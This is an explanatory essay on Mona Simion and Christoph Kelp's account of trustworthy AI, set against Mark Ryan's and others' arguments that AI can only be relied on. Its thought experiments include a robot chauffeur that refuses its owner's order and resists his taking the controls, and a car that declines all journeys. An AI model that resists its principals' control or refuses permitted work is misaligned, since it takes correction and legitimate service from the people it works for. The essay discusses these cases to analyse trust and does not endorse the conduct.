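# Mona Simion on whether AI can be trusted or only relied on

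## Trust, reliance and the case against trusting AI

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance. People rely on alarm clocks, the weather and one another's habits. Most of these philosophers think trust involves something more, and many think it makes sense to trust only someone who can care about the person trusting them or answer for their own actions. If that is right, people can rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system but cannot trust it, and the common phrase "trustworthy AI" rests on a confusion. The philosopher Mona Simion disagrees. She and her co-author Christoph Kelp argue that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations, and that an AI has obligations because it has functions.

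Simion has been Professor of Philosophy at Oxford since 2026. According to the University of Oxford's *Mona Simion* page, she previously directed the Cogito Epistemology Research Centre at Glasgow, where she and Kelp developed their account. Exeter College (2026) announced in June that the European Research Council, an EU funding body, had awarded her €2.5 million for AI-KNOW, a five-year project that starts in April 2027. Its main question is whether AI systems can know and understand things, but its objectives, listed on the EU's research project database CORDIS, also include "principles for when to trust AI outputs".

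### What trust adds to reliance

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, give everyday examples: we rely on the temperature not to drop suddenly by twenty degrees, on a colleague to fix a jammed printer, and on the corner shop to still be there tomorrow when we run out of milk. The expectation can fall well short of certainty. Richard Holton describes relying on an event as planning on it, which a person can do despite having doubts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adopts his definition. Katherine Hawley describes trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", and philosophers disagree about what that factor is.

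Most writers try to distinguish trust from reliance by asking how people may fairly react when things go wrong. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the source of much of the later discussion, gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed in him, but he would not have let them down. People who trust, by contrast, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

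*The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports a pair of cases from Hawley. In the first, someone habitually brings too much lunch to work, and a colleague gets used to eating the leftovers. If one day there are none, the colleague goes hungry but has no grievance. In the second, the two enjoy eating together, discuss the next day's menu and say how much they look forward to it. If there is no food to share that day, the person who usually brings it owes the colleague an apology. The colleague depends on the food equally in both cases, so dependence alone cannot be enough to make betrayal possible. Hawley adds that if a shelf gives way under a vase, feeling betrayed by the shelf would be out of place, however much the vase mattered.

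The test has exceptions. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car, half expecting the worst, in the hope that doing so will encourage responsibility. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and if it goes badly, the parents arguably have no grounds to feel betrayed. Still, the possibility of betrayal is the usual way to distinguish trust from reliance, and the argument against trusting AI depends heavily on it.

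A second, equally important distinction is between trust and trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude towards a person or thing, while trustworthiness is a property of that person or thing, so one can exist without the other. People often trust swindlers and fail to trust honest people. Many people say they trust their cars or chatbots, but that does not settle whether cars or chatbots are trustworthy.

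### Goodwill and normative expectation

Baier proposes that the extra factor is goodwill. She imagines that someone has poisoned food on the shelves of a local shop. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there because they count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off. These customers rely on other people's fear and no longer trust them. They may also rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, and they trust him as well to the extent that they count on him to want his customers unharmed. On this account, trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". The account explains betrayal well, because the betrayed person is hurt by discovering that the goodwill was missing.

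In 1996 Karen Jones refined the view by arguing that the trusted person must also be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. This explains why trust can be unwelcome, since people who object to being trusted mind being counted on, not being thought to have goodwill. Jones herself concluded that machinery can at most be reliable, because only things with wills can have goodwill, and that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Her examples of things with wills in a generous sense are firms and government bodies, so these, rather than AI, are probably the artificial agents she had in mind.

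The goodwill account of trust has problems even when applied to trust between people. People trust strangers to behave decently without supposing that the strangers feel anything for them, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Jones herself later gave up the account because goodwill covers too little if it means friendly feeling and explains nothing if it means any positive motive. An argument against trusting AI that rested on goodwill alone would have the same problems.

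Many philosophers have therefore turned to a normative account, on which trust involves expecting something of someone, not just expecting that it will happen. A commuter's expectation that the train will be crowded is predictive, while a parent's expectation that a babysitter will watch the children is normative, because it is based on what babysitters ought to do. Margaret Urban Walker, who developed the idea, puts few limits on motive. Someone who does what they should can be trustworthy whether they act from goodwill, pride in their role or "fear of penalties for poor performance".

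### Ryan's argument

Mark Ryan, then at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, applied each of these accounts to AI. His paper, *In AI We Trust* (2020), criticises the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which the Commission's High-Level Expert Group presented in April 2019. The guidelines list seven requirements for AI systems, including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability. Ryan objects that the group also wanted people to trust the technology itself. He does not object to requirements of that kind, or to the group's call for trustworthy designers and organisations and trustworthy social and technical arrangements around the system.

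Ryan breaks trust between two parties, A and B, into five components and asks which ones each of three rival accounts includes. These are the goodwill account (which he calls affective), the normative account and the rational account. The rational account treats trust as a calculation in which A looks at the evidence, weighs the risk and predicts that B will come through.

| Component | Rational | Goodwill | Normative | Does AI qualify, according to Ryan? |
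|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has confidence that B will do X | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A believes B is competent to do X | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A is vulnerable to what B does | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A may feel betrayed if B fails | no | yes | yes | no |
| A attributes a certain motive to B | any motive will do | goodwill towards A | commitment to the relationship with A | only where any motive will do |

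Ryan readily grants the first three components. Confidence in AI was patchy when he wrote, and he cites a survey in which half of 1,000 Americans said they feared it, but people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too. He regards competence as mostly an engineering matter. Chess programs fell short in the early 1990s but no longer do, and he sees no reason why other systems should not improve similarly (he sets moral competence aside for later). Vulnerability is the easiest to grant, because passengers in self-driving cars risk injury, bank customers risk their money, and even people who never chose to delegate anything to an AI have to live with its decisions.

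So the case rests on betrayal and motive. On betrayal, Ryan starts with a computer that will not switch on, a lift that is out of order and a dog that has torn up the couch. All three are disappointing, but nobody can sensibly call any of them a traitor. He then takes up a harder example from Herman Tavani, a philosopher of technology, who imagines owning an autonomous car with a humanlike robot chauffeur, "Johnny-Bot". Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital quickly, so he orders Johnny-Bot to drive through a red light. The robot refuses because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani feels let down, but he concedes that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, because given its programming it could not freely have done anything else. Ryan agrees and concludes more generally that only full moral agents can betray.

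The example is less clear-cut than Ryan makes it. Baier treated feeling let down, like feeling betrayed, as a sign of trust rather than mere reliance, so by her test Tavani's first reaction is that of someone who trusted. The argument depends on the further claim that this reaction was unwarranted. That claim comes from a view about freedom and moral agency, and the feelings of the man in the car do not establish it.

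Ryan also borrows Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer to argue against the rational account. The employer treats the women on his staff well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. If they know this, they can rely on him, and he could disappoint them but not betray them. Yet on the rational account they could trust him, because his record is good and their prediction that he will treat them well is sound. Ryan takes this as proof that the account describes reliance rather than trust. He adds two points from Onora O'Neill. The first is that people sometimes trust those with poor records, as the parties to an amnesty or a peace treaty must. The second is that competent judges with the same evidence should agree on how reliable someone is, but nobody expects them to agree on whether to trust that person.

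This is a persuasive objection to the rational account if one already thinks that trust must be open to betrayal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Faulkner recognises a predictive kind of trust, which consists of reliance plus the belief that the other party will deliver. He counts this as genuine trust, even though it can only be disappointed, not betrayed. A follower of Faulkner could accept every fact that Ryan cites about AI and still say that people trust it in the predictive sense, so to that extent the dispute is about what the word "trust" means.

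The employer also fits the goodwill account better than the normative one. Ryan cites Walker as a source for the normative account, but Walker allows fear of penalties as a motive, so an employer who behaves as he should out of fear could pass her test. Ryan requires a commitment to the relationship, which adds a condition on motive to an account that had almost none in Walker's version.

Ryan accepts the two remaining accounts, the goodwill and the normative, as accounts of real trust. He argues that AI fails the goodwill account because it feels nothing. Engineers may program a system to imitate an emotional response, but the system is not moved by someone counting on it and its own decisions do not matter to it, so it cannot act out of care for anybody.

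AI fails the normative account of trust because it cannot bear responsibility. In Ryan's version, the trusted party must understand what someone has entrusted to them, be free to decide whether doing it is right, and be a fit subject of blame if they fail. He illustrates this freedom with a friend who asks someone to keep secret that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement. Going to the police would break the friend's trust but would be justified. Ryan holds that an AI cannot be answerable for such a choice.

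Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because nobody fully controls their behaviour and it would therefore be unjust to hold anybody responsible for it. Ryan replies that makers still have a duty to sell safe products, even when a product surprises them. If a highly automated car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, the manufacturer cannot blame the car. He thinks manufacturers that could do so probably would, since it would let them develop faster while putting other people at risk. This is hard to fault as policy, but it shows only that society should not let makers shift their blame onto an AI. It doesn't settle whether an AI could itself deserve any blame, and on that question Ryan relies on the premise from the Johnny-Bot case that AI is not a moral agent.

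Ryan also rejects two accounts of how people could trust machines. Mark Coeckelbergh had suggested that people can have "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to them as social partners; Ryan classes this as misplaced trust. Jeff Buechner and Tavani had argued that people trust whole networks of humans, organisations and artificial agents, as bidders do on eBay. Ryan answers that bidders trust the company and its staff but only rely on the website. He uses one of Buechner and Tavani's own examples, in which a passenger who gets poor service on a flight may resent the airline without resenting any individual who works there. He concludes that trust in a whole does not automatically extend to its parts, human or artificial.

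Ryan's argument has a larger gap. It proceeds by elimination, so its conclusion depends on which accounts of trust it considers. Ryan does not consider Hawley's 2014 proposal that trust concerns people's commitments, whatever their motives for keeping them, and Simion and Kelp's obligation account came later. Someone who accepts either account needs a separate argument before concluding that AI cannot be trusted.

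### "Reliable AI"

Ryan warns that calling AI trustworthy devalues trust between people. He thinks it also anthropomorphises the technology, inviting users to credit it with feelings it lacks, and draws responsibility away from those who develop and use AI, because the system is blamed for a breach of trust instead of its makers. He recommends that people working on AI ethics replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and focus on making the organisations behind it trustworthy. Three years later, Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, observed that official documents still used "trustworthy AI" despite the criticism, and examined the legal, psychological and other reasons that might justify keeping it.

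Ryan's warning about responsibility is the best supported of the three, because he can point to companies' interest in shifting blame. He also claims that calling AI "trustworthy" leads people to value human trust less, but he offers no evidence that this has happened.

This argument concerned narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks such as detecting insurance fraud or predicting the onset of disease. Ryan set general AI aside because the expert group was not concerned with it and it was still speculative. The AI agents of 2026, which take on many kinds of work for the same user, do not fit his definition of narrow AI, and parts of his argument do not apply to them without revision. Ryan describes an AI's responses as pre-defined by criteria or rules that its developers put in. That description suits a simple controller much better than a general model whose behaviour emerges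 from training, and it was already hard to reconcile with his own remark that AI often surprises its creators. He also claims that Johnny-Bot could not have done otherwise, but an agent that weighs an instruction against other considerations, and sometimes changes its answer when the user explains the emergency, has no single scripted response to the red light. Its code and inputs may still determine what it does, but if having one's actions determined by prior causes rules out betrayal, humans may be incapable of betrayal too.

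Ryan's two central premises, that AI has no feelings and that it bears no moral responsibility, never depended on AI being narrow. A system could handle both tax returns and travel plans without feeling anything about either. But a sceptic would now need new arguments for both premises. On feelings, it isn't enough to say that the system was programmed to respond as it does. The system's expressions of concern don't settle the question either, since a model trained on human writing would produce them whether or not it felt anything. On responsibility, an assistant that refuses to help with a kidnapping does outwardly what Ryan wanted from the trusted friend. The sceptic has to explain why the refusal is not a moral choice, and what blaming the assistant would lack that blaming the friend has. Ryan's warning about developers needs no new argument, because the maker of a general-purpose agent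 has at least as much to gain as a carmaker from saying that the machine decided.

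## How Simion and Kelp define a trustworthy AI

Ryan's argument left room for an account of trustworthiness that does not depend on motive or blame, and Simion and Kelp offer one. Their interest is partly practical. If neither doctors nor patients trust an AI's diagnoses, they are unlikely to follow them, even when doing so would benefit patients. But people should trust only what is trustworthy, so the first task is to work out what makes an AI trustworthy, a question that governments and companies have mostly answered with lists.

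### Two complaints about lists

Lists of requirements for trustworthy AI typically include safety, fairness, robustness, transparency and explainability, but they differ. The European Commission's expert group has seven requirements, including human oversight and societal and environmental well-being. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency is now revising, also lists seven, but it omits those two and includes explainability, which has no separate heading on the European list. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which draws on a discussion among institute leaders at George Washington University, reports that there is still no widespread agreement on what "trustworthy AI" means.

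Simion and Kelp think that even a list of features that separated trustworthy AIs from untrustworthy ones without a single mistake would not explain why explainability belongs on it, or why transparency does or doesn't. This matters for unusual systems, because a list that fits the familiar examples may fit only those. People then risk relying on a new system that doesn't deserve it, or refusing to trust one that does. In *Relativistic conceptions of trustworthiness*, Smart, Hall and Boniface (2021) make the same complaint about a list of features for national identification systems, which includes security, privacy and resilience. They accept that these may be the right features, but want to know why they matter to trustworthiness.

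Simion and Kelp also complain that the lists ignore the difference between trust and reliance, since a system could have every feature on a list and still be merely reliable. Ryan would agree, and would advise policymakers to drop the word "trustworthy". Simion and Kelp instead look for a kind of trustworthiness that goes beyond reliability and that an AI could have.

Simion and Kelp argue that this excludes accounts that require a human kind of psychology, such as the goodwill account or Nancy Potter's view that trustworthiness is a virtue of character. They say that some manufacturing robots and self-driving cars are trustworthy and some are not, and that this would still be so if it turned out that none of them had a will or a character. They also quote Simon Blackburn, who observes that people often trust others without knowing much about their psychology, assuming only that they have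 "traits sufficient to get the job done".

Blackburn's remark gives them limited support, because not knowing much about someone's psychology is different from believing they have none. The test cases are also unlikely to persuade a sceptic. Ryan could agree that some self-driving cars are better than others and say that the better ones are just more reliable.

### Hawley's commitment account

Katherine Hawley's commitment account looks easier to extend to machines because it doesn't depend on motives. *How to be trustworthy* (Hawley 2019) defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments, which takes diligence in keeping existing commitments and caution about taking on new ones. Liars are untrustworthy, but so are some well-meaning people, such as the "terribly nice" person in *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence* (Hawley 2015), who can't refuse a request, takes on too much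 and misses deadlines.

The question of trustworthiness arises only where there is a commitment. Simion and Kelp give the example of someone who buys coffee at the same shop every morning. The shop can rely on this customer, but the customer never committed to coming, so staying home would not make them untrustworthy.

An AI does not literally make commitments. Simion and Kelp suggest, on Hawley's behalf, that its designers' intentions could take the place of commitments. A cancer-diagnosis system would then be "committed" to identifying tumours because its designers intended it to.

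This definition has a problem when a system is badly designed. A system might be unable to recognise the simplest, most common tumours because its designers never gave it the ability. It would still do everything its design requires, so it would have no unfulfilled commitments and would count as just as trustworthy as a system that can recognise them. And if the designers included an instruction that makes the system crash whenever it meets a common tumour, it would fulfil a commitment each time it crashed.

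Hawley has a reply to the problem of people who fail to take on commitments they should have taken on. *Trustworthiness*, a chapter of her book, explains that people acquire meta-commitments, or commitments to take on further commitments, through friendship, work and other social engagements. Hawley allows that these can make accepting a new commitment a matter of trustworthiness. By analogy, a cancer-diagnosis system might have a meta-commitment to recognise common tumours simply because it is a cancer-diagnosis system. But if an AI's commitments come from its design, this one would have to come from a design plan for cancer-diagnosis systems in general. There is no such plan, because design plans exist for particular products and models rather than for whole kinds of artefact.

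Simion and Kelp's last case is a self-driving car that takes on no commitments, not even to drive to City Hall when its passenger asks. It can never leave a commitment unfulfilled, so by Hawley's definition nothing counts against its trustworthiness. Simion and Kelp think it is plainly less trustworthy than a car that accepts journeys and sometimes fails to complete them.

This case is weaker than the ones about tumours. Hawley knew that people can avoid breaking promises by making none. She calls this over-caution a vice, opposed to the vice of over-commitment, and accepts that it has drawbacks for other people. A defender of Hawley could say that the car is useless but not untrustworthy.

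The tumour cases count against a version of the account that Simion and Kelp built themselves. If a defender located the commitments elsewhere, such as in the manufacturer's promises to the hospital, the commitments would be the manufacturer's, which would not show that the AI is trustworthy.

### From commitments to obligations

Simion and Kelp's solution is to replace commitments with obligations, which a person or thing can have without taking them on. They set out the general definition in *What Is Trustworthiness?* (2023), and *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation* (Simion and Willard-Kyle 2023) restates it. The definition begins with an ideal: someone is maximally trustworthy to do X if and only if they have a maximally strong disposition to fulfil their obligations to do X. A disposition is a tendency that shows in the right conditions, as sugar's tendency to dissolve shows in water.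 The more likely someone is to do X when they have an obligation to and conditions are suitable, the stronger their disposition.

Hardly anyone is maximally trustworthy, so the definition counts people as more trustworthy the closer they come to the maximum. Simion and Willard-Kyle use the example of washing the dishes. George usually does them when he should, but may not if the Eurovision final is on or he has nearly finished a book. Ann may also skip them during Eurovision, but not to finish a book, so she is more trustworthy in this respect.

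Whether either of them counts as trustworthy outright depends on a threshold that varies with context. The threshold is higher if they are professional dishwashers in a restaurant than if they are somebody's teenage children.

Because the definition concerns dispositions, a person's record is only evidence of trustworthiness. Suppose one friend turns up to all ten lunches as promised, and another turns up to nine but misses the tenth because of a sudden lockdown. Simion and Willard-Kyle regard the two as equally trustworthy. In another of their cases, George looks after a friend's dog successfully, but only because his parents go to great lengths to make sure that he does, so he is not trustworthy.

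Simion and Kelp's definition doesn't require any particular motive. The Glasgow philosopher Carter, in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, contrasts this with Diego Gambetta's view, which requires people to fulfil their commitments "willingly". The obligations also need not be moral, so a professional thief can be maximally trustworthy when it comes to fulfilling a contract for stolen goods.

So far, the definition covers only being trustworthy to do a particular thing. People also say that Ann is a trustworthy physician, or simply that she is trustworthy. Philosophers call the first use attributive and the second predicative. Both involve several tasks, so the threshold has a breadth, which is the range of tasks that count, and a depth, which is how strong the disposition must be for each task.

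When someone calls Ann "a trustworthy physician", her job determines the relevant tasks, such as diagnosing illness and prescribing medicine. The speakers' interests then affect which of these tasks count, since Ann's patients may care about different tasks than the people who run the hospital. When someone simply calls Ann "trustworthy", no job is specified, so the speakers' interests determine the tasks. Simion and Kelp also allow a context to supply several alternative sets of tasks. A person only has to meet the standard for every task in one set, so two people can be trustworthy in different ways.

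Kelp and Simion (2024) say their account in *Trustworthy AI* is primarily about AI being trustworthy to do particular things. If the account extends further, they think it naturally covers attributive uses, such as "a trustworthy diagnostic system", rather than calling an AI trustworthy without qualification.

### How functions create obligations

To apply the definition to AI, Simion and Kelp have to show that an AI has obligations, and they argue that it does because it has functions. They begin with the heart, whose function is to pump blood. Hearts pumped blood in earlier generations, this benefited the creatures that had them, and the benefit helps explain why hearts still exist. A function that comes from such a history is called an etiological function.

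Anything with a function has standards it should meet. Simion and Kelp distinguish how a heart should work, what it should achieve and the conditions in which it should achieve it. It should beat at a certain rate, and when it does so while properly connected to arteries and veins, it should pump blood. A heart that does not beat at a normal rate is malfunctioning, and we can say so without assuming it has a mind. Simion and Kelp mean this kind of "should" when they write about obligations that come from a function.

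Social practices can have etiological functions too. Simion and Kelp think people still tell one another things partly because doing so has given hearers knowledge, which benefited them. The practice therefore malfunctions when speakers assert what they do not know.

Unlike hearts, artefacts have designers, and an artefact's design function is whatever its designers intended it to do. It has this function even if it never performs it, and Simion and Kelp point out that the Museum of Failed Inventions is full of such objects. Many artefacts also acquire an etiological function. A knife has the design function of cutting because its maker intended it to cut. Cutting is also its etiological function, because earlier knives cut things, which was useful to their owners and helps explain why knives still exist.

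Usually the two functions require the same thing, but they can conflict. Suppose a designer deliberately gives a knife a blade too soft to cut reliably. The knife works as its designer intended but fails to do what knives are for. Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological standard prevails in such cases, because "reliable function fulfilment comes first in functional items" and only working in the etiologically proper way achieves it. They add that later designs tend to adopt whatever works more reliably. That is plausible as a claim about manufacturers, but it does not show which standard a badly designed knife ought to meet today. Their answer to that question depends on the claim that reliable function fulfilment comes first, which they assert more than argue for.

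An AI is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come from its design function, its etiological function or both. If these obligations conflict, the etiological ones prevail. An AI that is the first of its kind has no history to give it an etiological function, so its obligations can come only from its design function.

### Two cancer-diagnosis systems

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, describes how cancer-diagnosis systems get their etiological function. Developers train them to be accurate, which means catching tumours (sensitivity) and avoiding false alarms (specificity), and the systems stay in use because they are accurate. His example is an AI that can predict more reliably than people using standard tools whether bladder cancer is likely to spread, based on the tumour's appearance.

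Two hypothetical systems, A and B, have the following success rates. A's designers intended it to do all three tasks. B's designers intended it to do all but the one involving common tumours, and B works exactly as they intended.

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a common tumour when there is one | 96% | 0% |
| Flag a rare tumour when there is one | 70% | 92% |
| Clear a healthy scan | 95% | 95% |

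Systems of this kind remain in use partly because they recognise tumours, including common ones. B is one of these systems, so it has an obligation to flag common tumours whatever its designers wanted. If obligations came only from design, B would have no such obligation, and its 0% would not count against it. On this task, A is 4 percentage points from the maximum and B is 100 points from it. A system designed to crash on common tumours would do as badly as B. The obligation account therefore succeeds where the design-based version of Hawley's account failed.

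The percentages measure dispositions only when they are recorded under normal conditions. If a faulty scanner sends A blurred images and A's detection rate drops to 60%, A is still as trustworthy as before, like the friend caught in the lockdown.

Suppose a screening clinic needs a rate of at least 90% for both common tumours and healthy scans. A passes and B fails. If the clinic decides to let the system work without a radiologist and raises the standard for common tumours to 98%, A fails too, although A has not changed.

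A specialist centre whose doctors have already ruled out common tumours might instead want at least 90% on rare ones. By that standard, B is trustworthy to flag rare tumours and A is not.

It is less clear whether the specialists could truthfully call B "a trustworthy cancer-diagnosis system". Recognising common tumours is part of the job, but the speakers' interests also help determine which tasks count, and Simion and Kelp do not say how far those interests can narrow the job. The definition also does not rank A and B overall, because it includes no rule for weighing success with rare tumours against failure with common ones. Simion and Kelp avoid this problem in their own example by comparing a defective system with one that is normal in every respect.

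If an AI's trustworthiness depends on who is asking, it might not seem to be a property of the AI at all. Smart and colleagues raise this worry with the example of a driverless car that a terrorist trusts to drive into a crowd. If being trustworthy meant doing whatever one is trusted to do, a car that obeyed would be trustworthy to the terrorist but not to the pedestrians. If it took him to the police station instead, the verdicts would be reversed.

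The obligation account has an answer, because trusting a car to do something does not oblige the car to do it. The car's obligations come from its functions, and running people over is not one of them, since it does not explain why driverless cars have stayed in use. A car that drives to the police station therefore breaks no obligation to the terrorist. On this account, speakers' interests affect which tasks and what standard they have in mind when they call something trustworthy, but not the car's obligations or how strongly it is disposed to meet them.

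### What belongs on a list

On Simion and Kelp's account, a property belongs on a policy list of what makes a particular kind of AI trustworthy if having it is part of being disposed to meet that kind's functional obligations. Safety and justice belong on the list to the extent that they are part of working in the way that has kept such systems in existence. The right list can therefore vary between kinds of AI. NIST already tells developers to balance the characteristics on its list according to the system, and Simion and Kelp's account offers a reason for doing so.

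The account also separates trustworthiness from reliability. A computer may reliably warm the room it stands in, but because it has no obligation to do so, the question of whether it is trustworthy for that task does not arise. The two are much closer when a system has a functional obligation to perform the task. If a system has such an obligation to flag tumours and does so reliably in normal conditions, that makes it trustworthy to flag them. Someone who thinks trust requires a will or a conscience will see this as only reliability in meeting a standard.

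Simion and Kelp illustrate their test with explainability. They think a credit-scoring system plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, because people whose mortgage applications fail need to know why to improve their scores. A diagnostic system often need not be explainable to patients, because the function of an explanation is to produce understanding, and in complicated medical cases a layperson will understand little however much explanation they get. This reasoning doesn't necessarily apply to doctors, since a radiologist deciding whether to overrule the system may well need an explanation and understand it.

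The credit example is harder to derive from the account than Simion and Kelp suggest. Rejected applicants benefit from explanations, but an etiological function depends on the benefits that explain why a kind of system still exists. Lenders may keep using credit scoring mainly because it helps them predict who will repay. If explanations to applicants played no part in keeping these systems in use, and the designers of a particular system never intended it to provide them, that system could leave all its decisions unexplained and still be trustworthy by Simion and Kelp's definition.

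## Their answers on goodwill, betrayal and responsibility

Simion and Kelp's definition of trustworthiness leaves out goodwill, betrayal and blame, which sceptics use to distinguish trust from reliance. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group, calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because he thinks only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the usual argument for this view. It holds that a thing is trustworthy only if it has suitable motives, has goodwill or keeps its moral obligations to the person trusting it. AI systems do none of this, so according to the argument they can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, and it would make no sense to ask which of two diagnostic systems deserves more trust.

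Simion and Kelp deny the first premise because they think obligations that come from a function are enough. Whether a sceptic should give up the premise depends on Simion and Kelp's answers about goodwill, betrayal and responsibility, and some of those answers are better than others.

### Goodwill and the network account

Simion and Kelp object that requiring goodwill is too anthropocentric. Their main evidence is Blackburn's remark about trusting people whose psychology we know little about, which they extend from trust to trustworthiness. They argue that if trustworthiness required goodwill, such trust would be misplaced, and it doesn't appear to be.

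This argument is too quick, because goodwill may matter even when the person trusting never thinks about it. People can safely drink tap water without knowing any chemistry, but their safety still depends on what is in the water. Similarly, a patient who never thinks about a surgeon's motives may be trusting well because the surgeon does care about patients. The better argument against requiring goodwill is the one that led Jones to give up the requirement even for trust between people.

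Song (2023) still defends goodwill as a necessary condition for trustworthiness. Her paper, *Network of AI and trustworthy*, is one of four commentaries on Simion and Kelp in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy*. As Kelp and Simion report her argument, philosophers dispute whether any AI is trustworthy, so excluding today's systems doesn't clearly count against a theory. The goodwill account also allows for trustworthy AI in the future, if systems acquire the right kind of agency and goodwill.

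Kelp and Simion answer that philosophers doubt that trustworthy AI exists because they find accounts like the goodwill account attractive, so the doubt can't independently support that account. This is fair, but Kelp and Simion's own judgement that some self-driving cars are trustworthy has the same problem, since it appeals mainly to people who already think trust does not need a will.

Song's own proposal, the network account, is that the proper object of trust is the whole network around an AI, which includes the technology, its designers, the companies involved, and social and legal institutions. The technology must be reliable and the other parties trustworthy. *A Network Account of Trustworthy AI* (2024), the abstract of a talk on the proposal, specifies that designers and companies must keep their commitments out of goodwill, and that there must be well-established social systems for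 the use of AI. A patient whose hospital uses cancer-diagnosis software would then rely on the software and trust the network that includes it.

Ryan rejected an earlier network view, arguing that trust in a whole does not automatically extend to its parts. Song can agree, because she doesn't claim that the software is trustworthy by itself. Their practical advice is also similar, since both want reliable systems and trustworthy organisations. They differ mostly over whether to call the result "trustworthy AI".

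One of Kelp and Simion's two objections to the network account is that if people can trust networks, and trust requires the possibility of betrayal, then networks must be able to betray people. They find this no more or less plausible than betrayal by an AI. Song has the stronger position here, because we can accept that networks betray people without first settling anything about machine minds. Networks contain people who make promises and break them, and most of us know what it is like to resent an airline without resenting anyone who works there.

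Their other objection is harder to meet. A network can treat a group unjustly, as in systemic racism or sexism, even when everyone in it means well and all its technology is reliable. Song's conditions seem to imply that people should trust such a network. She could reply that its institutions are not sound, but she would then be adding a requirement of justice that goodwill does not guarantee. (The obligation account has a similar difficulty, since a system can perform its function well and still treat people unfairly.)

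Song has since rethought the proposal with Savulescu and Dunn in *Beyond the algorithm* (2026), through what their subtitle calls "lexical threshold-based multidimensional utility analysis". In ethics, a lexical ordering ranks one value so far above another that no amount of the lower can make up for a shortfall in the higher. A test that put a minimum standard of fairness first would exclude the well-meaning but unjust network, however accurate its software.

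### Whether an AI can betray anyone

Song also objects that the obligation account implies that AI can betray people, which she considers an unwelcome result. Kelp and Simion reconstruct her reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Trust is possible only where betrayal is possible.
2. If something is trustworthy, it is permissible to trust it.
3. If it is permissible to trust something, it is possible to trust it.
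4. On the obligation account, some AI systems can be trustworthy.
5. So, on the obligation account, AI systems can betray people.

They deny that if someone is trustworthy, it must be permissible to trust them. Suppose a joker surrounds a trustworthy person with misleading evidence that they are a crook. It is impermissible for anyone who sees the evidence to trust this person, who is still trustworthy. Similarly, a claim can be true even when nobody has good reason to believe it. In a footnote, they also wonder whether everything permissible must be possible, and say they don't know whether it is impermissible to be a round square.

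The joker example defeats the premise as stated, but Song's argument needs only a weaker one. Without the misleading evidence, people could permissibly trust the victim again. The argument still works if anything trustworthy is something that a well-informed person could permissibly trust.

The joker also seems to conflict with Simion and Kelp's remark in 2023 that "presumably, we should trust" someone to do something they are trustworthy to do. Simion and Willard-Kyle make the same remark about people and show how to reconcile the two by treating it as an ideal, in which people trust one another to do exactly what each is trustworthy to do. In practice, people have to go by their evidence. Someone with misleading evidence that another person is dishonest may not be entitled to trust them, while the victim of a skilful con may be entitled to trust the con artist.

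On this reading, the remark is consistent with the joker example. Another claim in the 2023 paper, that rational trust requires trustworthiness, fits less well, because the con artist's victim seems to trust rationally. This reading also supports Song's argument, which needs only that it be possible to trust a trustworthy AI. That must be possible if trust ideally matches trustworthiness.

So a lot depends on Kelp and Simion's other reply, that betrayal by an AI may not be so strange. In their version of Hawley's first lunch case, co-workers can rely on a colleague's extra sandwiches but can't feel betrayed if he brings none, because no norm requires him to. Kelp and Simion conclude that reliance goes with predictive expectation and trust with normative expectation. An AI's functions create norms for it, so people can have normative expectations of it. If betrayal means only failing such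 an expectation, an AI can betray them.

Some philosophers who speak of trust in AI distinguish it from reliance differently. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron's claim that a sound inductive basis can make it appropriate to trust an AI that nobody can explain. By the sandwich test, a good record alone would justify only reliance, and trust would require the system to have an obligation.

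Kelp and Simion's reply has a problem, because it also applies to Hawley's shelf. A shelf's function is to hold things up, so on their theory the owner of the vase can expect this of it and should be able to feel betrayed when it gives way. Hawley's second lunch case suggests that the reply leaves out the idea of wronging someone. The colleague who forgets the food owes an apology to a particular person, while a shelf that fails to do what it should has not wronged anyone.

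Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, draw a similar contrast. When a doctor misdiagnoses a patient or a friend gives away a secret, the injured person can demand an explanation or an apology, but it would be inappropriate to expect loyalty from a lamp or an apology from a car. They think much the same seems to apply to algorithms. If so, functional norms entitle people to complain that a product is defective, but not to feel betrayed by it. AI assistants now apologise for their mistakes, but a sceptic will doubt that there is anyone there to be sorry.

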